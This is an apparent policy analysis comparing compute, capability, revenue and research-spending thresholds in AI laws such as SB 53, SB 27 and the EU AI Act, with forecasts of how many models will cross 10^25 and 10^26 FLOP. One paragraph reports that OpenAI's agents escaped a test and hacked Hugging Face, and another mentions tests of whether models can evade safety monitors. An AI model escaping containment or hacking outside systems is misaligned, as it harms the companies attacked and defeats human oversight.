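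Open-weight models as a group are closer to the frontier than that. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its index by about three months on average. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and still some months behind. An index built from public benchmarks may understate the gap, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

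But a short lag for open-weight models doesn't show that small developers are close behind, because many of the best-known open-weight models come from Alibaba and Meta, which are among the largest technology companies in the world. Small groups can modify and run these companies' models instead of training their own. Ansari adds that developers can compress capabilities that once needed a data centre into models for consumer hardware. If the danger reaches small groups through models that large companies release, a rule for the original publisher would do more good than a lower threshold for everyone who trains a model from scratch.

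General ability is also only a rough sign of danger. To justify covering small developers, a legislature would want evidence that models those developers had trained themselves gave real help with, for example, a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. The best-known incident of 2026 involved a large developer. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. A lower compute threshold would not have changed that, because the reporting rule depends on the kind of incident.

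There is a reasonable case for acting before such evidence arrives, because a small developer may have no safety staff, and if it publishes a dangerous model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. But a small developer that reaches a capability a year after the leaders adds little risk if anyone can already download an equally capable model from a larger company. It adds much more if the leaders have kept that capability behind safeguards, because its open release would then be the first model to offer the capability without them.

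### Testing models instead

Compute is a crude measure wherever lawmakers set the threshold, and a common reply is that they should regulate models by what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes what a serious test can involve. To assess the risk of a biological attack, evaluators might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare their success rates to see how much the model helps. The developer decides in advance which results would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

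Such a test comes too late for a developer to know before training whether a law covers it. It is also complicated to apply, and the California Business and Professions Code calls for the state's yearly review to favour simple definitions.

A fixed capability threshold would also reach small developers sooner than a fixed compute threshold. If methods become six times as efficient and operations 30% cheaper each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by about 99% in two years, while the cost of crossing a fixed compute threshold falls by about half. A capability test would therefore be a poor way to spare startups, although the startups it covered would at least have models with the relevant capability.

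Tests go out of date as well. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam once widely used to compare language models, stopped being useful within about five years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Errors in the questions make it hard to score much above 93%. A regulator who had set a threshold on MMLU could not now use it to tell a mediocre model from a leading one. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned more generally that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

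Developers would have to run many of the tests themselves, since they have the models and much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 relies on companies for this reason and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in a reassuring result, and a small developer may have nobody who knows how to run a biological or cyber evaluation.

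Kaplan proposes tests for the leading labs that would combine a general capability score, a check on whether models can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the labs to verify the results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A company with thousands of employees can accommodate such visitors, but hosting them would take up a noticeable share of a ten-person startup's working time.

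California may ask for safety testing from many more companies than the frontier developers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), state officials recommended in November that all AI companies meet baseline standards and undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Two recently signed laws are meant to supply the testers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. But according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the registry need not be fully working until 1 January 2029. If AB 1 passed on the same timetable as SB 53, its lower threshold would take effect a year before that.

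## The case for testing the size of the company instead

Cheaper chips let a small company train larger models, but they do not by themselves raise its revenue or its research budget. For that reason, some critics of compute thresholds want coverage to depend on the developer's size. Startup investors favour measuring size by revenue, while a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment favours spending on AI research. The choice matters most for labs that have raised billions of dollars but sell little or nothing, because a revenue test could exempt them even if they spend heavily on research.

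### Revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose partner Anjney Midha opposed SB 1047, published its case for revenue tests in May 2025. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a law cannot separate small developers from large ones by how they build models, because both have to spend heavily on training. A company earns revenue later, once it has found customers, and with enough revenue it can hire lawyers and auditors.

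Much of their essay explains why training costs are hard to count. Suppose one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million pretraining. A law would have to specify whether the new model cost $10 million or $50 million. In their most extreme example, DeepSeek made a model by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, and that all the research Meta and DeepSeek did beforehand cost close to $1 billion.

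A legislature can define which costs count, as California's did when it limited SB 1047's cost test to the price of computing. But a narrow definition can leave out most of what a developer spends. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run.

A revenue test protects startups only if the cutoff is high enough. The essay criticises the $5 million cutoff in a Colorado proposal, which many startups would exceed. It favours much higher cutoffs, such as the $100 billion in a Texas proposal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had $100 billion in revenue in 2025, so a law with that cutoff would have exempted two of the leading developers.

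Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the choice of test, since it invests in startups. In 2025 it led a $2 billion funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company that had not yet released a product. A revenue test would exempt such a company until it had large sales, however much it spent on training.

### Research spending

Dean Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds in his newsletter, wrote the Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. The paper includes sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a legislature could count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test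 with a compute threshold.

They expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. New labs have since raised a great deal of money, so the group of frontier companies may be less stable than they assumed. But a spending test covers a new lab as soon as it spends enough, without any change to the law.

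Their other arguments are about risk. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. A law that applies to the company can cover all its models, including the small ones. It can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems.

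Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because they keep changing their models and the systems around them. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, since a drug on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

The two tests differ most clearly for a lab that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has no revenue. A revenue test exempts it, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test covers it. Appenzeller and Perault argue that a startup's spending on training shouldn't make it "Big Tech." But their main argument for using revenue is that it shows who can afford to comply, and this lab plainly can. If compliance costs $2 million a year, the lab would spend less than 0.2% of its research budget on it.

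The tests also give different results for a retailer that has $5 billion in revenue and spends $30 million training a model for its own shops. The retailer counts as a large developer under a revenue test but not under a spending test. A legislature worried about severe risks from advanced AI has more reason to watch the lab than the retailer, and this supports using a test based on research spending.

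### Tests that combine compute and money

SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue are subject to "the bulk of its obligations", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

Legislators reached the $500 million figure by negotiation. A committee first added a $100 million revenue test to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that legislators made to address opposition. The figure has no more scientific basis than 10^26 does, but legislators can more easily judge what a company with that much revenue can afford.

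California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines compute with research spending. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. It would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which must meet two conditions, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*:

- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the last 12 months, counting computing and staff pay.
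- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

The spending condition almost entirely determines which companies the bill covers, since almost any company that meets it can easily afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The bill can therefore use a compute threshold ten times lower than SB 53's without reaching ordinary startups, however cheap computing becomes.

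SB 27 needs narrow coverage because its duties are severe. It would cap the share of computing power that a developer may use for frontier research, and make the developer wait before using a new model internally to speed up that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and computing use, and independent evaluators would check those reports (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

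According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them. The bill's two conditions don't limit how many developers it can cover, and more labs will meet them if research budgets keep growing. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

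### Four developers under three measures

The table shows how SB 53, the EU AI Act and SB 27 would apply to four hypothetical developers if each released its model in California and the EU, and if SB 27 became law with its present conditions.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | SB 27 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million in revenue, $100 million in research spending | Not covered | Covered, with systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered |
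| Non-profit: open-weight model just above 10^25 FLOP, $50 million in donations, all spent on research | Not covered | Covered, with systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered |
| Well-funded lab: run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.2 billion in research spending | Covered, with the lighter duties | Covered, with systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | Covered, if at least $1 billion of the spending counts |
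| Technology company: run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 billion in revenue, $10 billion in research spending | Covered, with the heavier duties | Covered, with systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | Covered |

Only the EU AI Act, which has no company-size test, covers the startup. The startup's training run costs about $38 million at October's prices, more than the company earns in a year. California's SB 53 doesn't currently cover it because the run falls below the law's high compute threshold. Low revenue would exempt the startup only from the heavier duties, so AB 1's lower threshold could bring it under the lighter ones.

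A small difference in compute could change which rules apply to the non-profit. All three measures cover only models above their thresholds, so a training run of exactly 10^25 FLOP would not trigger the EU's presumption. A little extra fine-tuning would trigger it, and the non-profit would then lose the Act's open-source exemption.

SB 53 does not define gross revenue, which could create a different problem for a larger non-profit. American accounting rules generally treat donations to a non-profit as revenue, but money that investors pay a company for shares is not revenue. A non-profit lab that received $600 million in donations might therefore count as large, while a startup that raised the same sum from investors would not.

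The well-funded lab's classification varies most across the three measures. It counts as a small developer under SB 53, although its final run alone costs about $380 million, but as one of the largest under SB 27. Its status under SB 27 could still depend on which spending counts, because Lifland and colleagues say that the bill includes only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. If the lab spent $300 million of its budget on smaller experimental models and the state excluded that amount, its total would fall to $900 million and the bill would not apply. The EU AI Act would generally not apply if the lab kept its model for internal research, since the Act regulates models that providers place on the EU market.

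All three measures cover the technology company, so a size test doesn't change its coverage. But if it had used better methods and never trained a model with more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 would not apply to it, despite its $100 billion in revenue. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes this a realistic possibility. Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold can spare small companies, but it cannot bring in a large company whose models stay below the threshold. SB 27, which has a lower compute threshold, would still cover the technology company.

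### Capable developers below the cutoff

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-size test could miss small developers whose models become dangerous. As better methods spread, a lab with a tenth of a covered developer's computing budget could match that developer's current model in little more than a year and still be far below SB 27's $1 billion cutoff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that governments would need special rules for the largest developers even then, because new dangers would probably appear in their models first. If only a few smaller firms had a dangerous capability, a separate law could cover them. If the capability spread widely, governments might restrict who could possess powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a serious threat to personal liberty. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they "do not have any very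 good answer" on how to regulate developers behind the frontier.

This gap is serious if a law aims to control every dangerous model, but it matters less if the law aims to give governments early warning, the purpose Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasise.

Small developers could also help large ones avoid SB 27. The bill would let a startup use a large developer's newest model for AI research immediately, while the large developer had to wait. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the large developer. They are more concerned that large developers could do their research with models below 10^25 FLOP. The cap and the waiting period do not cover these models, and better methods keep making them more capable. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for these models. Removing it would not affect startups as long as the bill kept its spending condition.

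### Affiliates and acquisitions

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer's size under the law can change as soon as another company buys it. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If a company with $2 billion in revenue bought the well-funded lab from the table, the lab would become a large frontier developer when the deal closed, even though its model and staff had not changed.

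Many likely buyers are AI companies that already comply with the heavier duties and could extend their procedures to the lab. A bank or carmaker buying its first AI lab would find it harder to comply. It would have to produce a safety framework for a technology it had not developed before, and the definition of a large developer includes no grace period.

Common control can also link unrelated businesses. If one person controls both a small AI lab and a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales, the lab counts as large. If an investor owns a minority stake and does not control the lab, the investor's revenue is not counted with the lab's, even if the investor is one of the world's largest companies. Two labs with similar financial backing could have different duties because of how their investors structured the deals.

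Without an affiliate rule, a large developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries and keep each below the cutoff. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes. Banking regulators look at common control, for example, and labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. This argument is persuasive when a company splits itself in two, but less so when it assigns costs to different research projects, because outsiders cannot easily see how the costs are assigned.

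### Money amounts go out of date too

Inflation lowers a fixed cutoff in real terms. At 3% a year, SB 53's $500 million cutoff would be worth about $431 million in today's money after five years, a fall of 14%. The cost of crossing a compute threshold will probably fall by much more, and a legislature can prevent the erosion by indexing the cutoff to inflation, as Anthropic's framework does for its revenue test.

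Growth in the AI industry could make a cutoff out of date much sooner. If a lab that spends $100 million a year on research doubled its budget every ten months, as the largest developers did with their training costs, it would pass $1 billion in a little under three years. By then the leaders might be spending many times more, and a cutoff that once covered only them would also cover companies well behind them. Adjusting the cutoff for inflation would barely help. Legislators would have to raise it as the industry grew, although probably less often than they would a compute threshold.

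### Whether revenue is easier to foresee than compute

Revenue is easier to measure than training compute. Companies already calculate their revenue for tax authorities and investors, and auditors often check the result. Training compute has no comparable accounting tradition. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether a developer should count the operations it used to generate artificial training data, or the operations in a run that failed and had to be restarted.

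SB 53 counts revenue from "the preceding calendar year" (DLA Piper, 2025), so a developer knows early in January whether its own revenue makes it a large developer for the rest of the year. Only a change in its affiliates could alter that status before the next January.

Compute is easier to predict further ahead because the developer controls it. A company that plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP can stop before it reaches 10^26. But a startup with $300 million in revenue cannot know whether it will pass $500 million next year. If revenue grows by 60%, to $480 million, the startup will have only the lighter duties, but if it grows by 70%, to $510 million, the heavier ones will apply from the following January.

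Developers also largely control their research spending, but SB 27 measures it over the last 12 months, so a company's status could change at any time of year. Suppose a lab has been spending $80 million a month, or $960 million a year, and raises this to $90 million a month. Its 12-month total will pass $1 billion in the fifth month. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version uses calendar years and includes planned spending, so a lab could usually work out its status from its annual budget.

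A spending test also needs a rule for how to count the cost of chips that a developer owns. If a company buys $3 billion of chips and pays its researchers $300 million a year, it spends $3.3 billion in the first year. But if it spreads the cost of the chips over five years, as accountants might, its spending counts as $900 million a year, which is below SB 27's cutoff.

These uncertainties mostly affect companies near a cutoff. The startup in the table, with $30 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending, can be almost certain that it will not pass $500 million or $1 billion next year unless a larger company buys it. But its next model could easily cross a compute threshold of 10^25.

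## How many models and developers will be covered

The burden of fixed thresholds on small developers depends partly on how many of them will cross one. Two forecasts from spring 2025 count models rather than developers, and one company can release several models a year. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected more than 200 above 10^26 by the start of 2030.

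### Dividing up the world's AI compute

Kumar and Manning work from the top down, starting with a projection of the total compute available for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their median forecast. They assign 40% of it, and later 30%, to training the models that developers release. They then divide this training compute among models that use different amounts of it, following the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023.

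The last step is the hardest, because a total amount of compute does not determine how many models it trains. In their data for 2023, models of between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP used 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP altogether. If every one of those models was at the top of the range, the number of models would be

(1.22 × 10^26) ÷ (5 × 10^25) ≈ 2.4

and if every one was at the bottom, it would be

(1.22 × 10^26) ÷ (5 × 10^24) ≈ 24

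The same total could therefore mean two or three models or two dozen.

Kumar and Manning narrow this down with two inputs. The first is the largest model's share of the year's training compute, which they put between 5% and 50%. The second is a slope that describes how the compute divides between large and small models. With a slope of 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size receive a tenth of the compute, and models up to half its size receive half. Their slope ranges from 0.9, where models up to a tenth of the largest model's size would receive 12.6% of the compute, to 1.1, where they would receive 7.9%.

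A simplified version of the method, with the slope fixed at 1, makes the effect of each input easier to see. Dividing the compute at each size by that size gives the number of models there. Adding these numbers up, from the threshold to the largest run, gives

new models above the threshold in a year ≈ ln(largest run ÷ threshold) ÷ largest model's share

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, ln(10) is about 2.3. If the largest model takes half of all training compute, about five models a year will be above that threshold. If it takes 5%, there will be about 46. Changing the slope to 0.9 or 1.1 alters these results by less than 2%, so nearly all the uncertainty close to the frontier comes from the largest model's share. That share depends on whether one company trains something far bigger than its rivals or several companies train models of similar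 size, which is hard to predict a year ahead.

With a share of 16%, near the geometric middle of Kumar and Manning's range, about 14 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. But the number of models above a fixed threshold rises over time, as the table shows. The table uses the same formula and share, starting from a largest run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, and growing it 4.1-fold a year.

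| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| 2026 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 33 | 18 | 14 |
| 2027 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 42 | 27 | 14 |
| 2028 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 50 | 36 | 14 |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by about nine each year. From 2025 through 2028, the new models add up to 149 above 10^25 and 91 above 10^26. Including the 21 models above 10^25 that came out before 2025 brings the first total to 170. Kumar and Manning's full method gives a median of 165 models above 10^25, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

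For a regulator with a fixed number of staff, the main advantage of a relative threshold is that it covers about the same number of new models each year (last column). With a fixed threshold of 10^25, the same regulator would have twice as many new models to examine in 2028 as in 2025.

### Counting models first

Epoch AI instead projected how many models developers would publish each year and then estimated how large those models would be.

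Epoch AI first estimated the compute used in the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030, and the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The number of "notable" models grows by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used, very expensive or the best of its kind at release. It estimated the other models' training compute from how such models compared with the largest run between 2010 and 2024, adjusting this pattern so that 11 models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then drew simulated models at random from the resulting distribution and counted those above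 each threshold.

Two other scenarios use different assumptions. In the conservative one, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and only three models a year use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest run. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, and 56 models reach that level. An earlier draft of the aggressive scenario had a $2 trillion cluster, but Epoch AI halved the figure after calculating how much electricity all the training would need.

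The table compares the forecasts for the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws. The brackets give Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

| Forecast | Start of 2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | End of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, median | – | – | – | 81 (45–148) | – |
| Epoch AI, conservative | – | about 10 | – | – | 61 |
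| Epoch AI, median | 10 | about 30 | 80 | – | 235 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | – | about 80 | – | – | 528 |

Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models about a year before Kumar and Manning's. By the end of 2028, Epoch AI's median would be around 140, close to the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

Faster growth in the largest run explains little of this difference. Growth of 4.6-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold makes the largest run only about 40% bigger after three years, which adds about two models a year in the simplified formula. The assumed distribution of compute across models matters more. Kumar and Manning's slope of about 1 implies a similar number of models in each tenfold range of compute. In Epoch AI's historical data, a few models are at the frontier and many more are well below it. As the largest run grows, 10^26 FLOP moves from the top of that distribution, where there are few models,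 to the middle, where there are many. Epoch AI expected 10^26 FLOP to be average for a notable model by 2030.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past years. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 to within five on average, across four high thresholds. Using data up to 2019, its average error was 8.5. An error of five matters little at a low threshold that dozens of models cross each year, but near the frontier it can be larger than the true number.

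### How the forecasts have done

Epoch AI also publishes the most detailed public list of models above 10^25 FLOP. It names 33 models that probably crossed that threshold and mentions another 22 that might have. As of November 2026, its newest entries dated from mid-2025.

The forecasts for the 10^25 threshold did well at first. Twelve of the 33 models were released or announced in the first five months of 2025, an annual rate of about 29. The simplified version of Kumar and Manning's method gives 24 for that year. If developers had merely kept up the early 2025 pace, about 76 models would have crossed the threshold by the end of November 2026, and Kumar and Manning's median for 2028 would be easy to reach.

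The forecasts for the 10^26 threshold have probably been too high. Only two models on the list are above it, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI marks its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above the threshold by the beginning of 2026, and the count is well short of that even if a few undisclosed models also qualified.

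The median forecast of about 30 models by the start of 2027 would have required many very large training runs in 2026. Anthropic contributed few, since it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If Vladimir Nesov's guesses in backslashN's forum discussion are right, and if Mythos and Fable count separately, Anthropic and Grok-3 account for about four models. The other 26 would have to come from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and everyone else. If those four companies supplied all of them, each would need six or seven within two years. The conservative scenario of about 10 models looks more likely, although nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

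An earlier forecast was also slightly premature. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model that Epoch AI knows to have passed that level was Grok-3, in February 2025.

Compute has grown about as fast as the forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or 4.1-fold a year, which matches Kumar and Manning's growth rate. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

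The companies have used much of that compute for purposes other than training the models they release. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute trained the models it released, compared with the 40% or 30% that Kumar and Manning assume for AI compute as a whole. In the simplified formula, halving the compute for released models would reduce the number of models above a fixed threshold by about four a year, unless Kumar and Manning's estimate of total compute is too low.

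OpenAI and Anthropic could have trained many more models above 10^26 operations than they seem to have done, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why so few known models are above that threshold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days at 40% of peak speed. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to You, enough to pay for about 50 runs of that size at October's rental prices. Better methods let both companies improve their models without doing more runs that large.

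Neither forecast accounts for that choice. Epoch AI considered including algorithmic progress but left it out because there was little evidence on whether it would lead developers to spend more or less on training. If the leading developers keep getting large gains from methods and reinforcement learning, the number of models above 10^26 will stay below the median forecasts for longer. But a company can change course quickly. Nesov guesses that the training compute for Anthropic's next large model is fifteen times the American threshold.

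### Why the current count is uncertain

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI estimates it. It has high-precision estimates for nine of the 33 models on its list. It marks another 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, including all of Google's models since Gemini 2.0 Pro. For some of the speculative entries, Epoch AI gives no figure and instead reasons from the model's quality and the number of chips its developer owns.

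When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figures for several models and estimated them from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

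Errors of that size matter because many models are close to the threshold. Twelve of the 33 have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less. One of them, Inflection-2.5, may not belong on the list. Its developer, the startup Inflection, said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead assumed that the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, which used 10^25.

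Estimates of training compute based on test scores also tend to be too high when methods improve. If a developer needs only a sixth of the compute that was normal a year earlier, a curve fitted to last year's models will overstate its new model's compute sixfold. Epoch AI anticipated this problem and did not use scores to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute. Kaplan said that outsiders typically overestimated Claude's training compute, so other figures on the list may be too high as well. But the error may be smaller for other companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he does not have their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

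Other gaps in the data make the count too low. Epoch AI knows only about models that developers have announced, while California's SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. Epoch AI's projections also include only notable models. In May 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative figure for general-purpose models. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds a hundred to a thousand times below the largest run. On its median trend, 10^25 FLOP would have entered that range during 2026.

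Small developers are especially likely to be missing from Epoch AI's count. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases by companies with many chips, the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold. All three searches could miss a startup's mediocre model even if it was above the threshold.

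The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But it counts OpenAI's o1 and o3 as separate models, and both probably started from an existing model too. Their pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, as one would expect if all three share a base model. Without o1 and o3, the list would have 31 models. A regulator that counted every modified version separately would get a much higher number.

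Official figures may eventually resolve some of this uncertainty. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out confidential information. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice, but does not give the number of providers. New York's register will begin in 2027, but only large frontier developers have to join it, so it will not show how many small ones the law covers.

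### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers.

| Type of developer | Developers and number of models | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| Large American AI and technology companies | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 2, xAI 2, Nvidia 1 | 24 |
| Large Chinese technology companies | ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 | 2 |
| Large company in another industry | Aramco, the Saudi oil company, 1 | 1 |
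| Younger, smaller AI companies | Mistral (France) 2, Inflection (US) 2, Zhipu (China) 2 | 6 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. Each of the three smaller companies had raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is more than a typical startup raises. No non-profit lab or university is on the list. The number of active developers can fall while the number of models rises. For example, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, but Inflection's two models remain in the count.

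The list has only xAI above 10^26 FLOP, plus Anthropic if the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right. OpenAI, Google and Meta have easily enough chips to cross this threshold and may have done so since. No public evidence shows that a small developer has crossed it, so California's lighter duties for small frontier developers may apply to very few companies so far, or to none.

Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 is compatible with very different numbers of developers. The list averages 2.75 models per developer, and at that ratio 165 models would come from 60 developers. But the 12 existing developers could also reach 165 on their own, which would increase the number of covered models fivefold without adding any small developers. They would need to add 132 models in three and a half years, or about three each per year. OpenAI has already exceeded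 that rate, releasing its eight in a little over two years.

The truth is probably between these two figures, and the evidence on chips suggests that large companies will account for most of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together used the equivalent of about six million H100s at the end of 2025. The world had about 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the world's AI compute was therefore outside the leading labs, but startups can't necessarily use it. Google and Meta, for example, also use their chips for other AI products, and Google rents some to cloud customers. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the total to grow quickly over the next few years.

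Chinese companies could increase the number of developers covered without increasing the number of small ones. They account for three of the 12 developers on the list and four of the 33 models. Many more were just below the threshold. Training took a third of 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek's V3 and about four fifths for Qwen2.5-72B, so a modest increase in compute would put either developer's next model over the threshold. The EU's AI Office would then have more providers to supervise, but it would learn little from companies with such large backers about the burden on a startup in Paris or Berlin.

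The models that passed older thresholds give some idea of which developers follow the leaders. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, were the first models above 10^23 FLOP, in 2017. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above that level and found 86 more that might exceed it. Companies had developed 71 of the 81, universities two, and government institutions two; companies and universities had developed the other six together. Nineteen came from China, some from new startups such as DeepSeek and Baichuan. Developers had published the parameters of 38 of the 81, mostly models below 10^24 FLOP.

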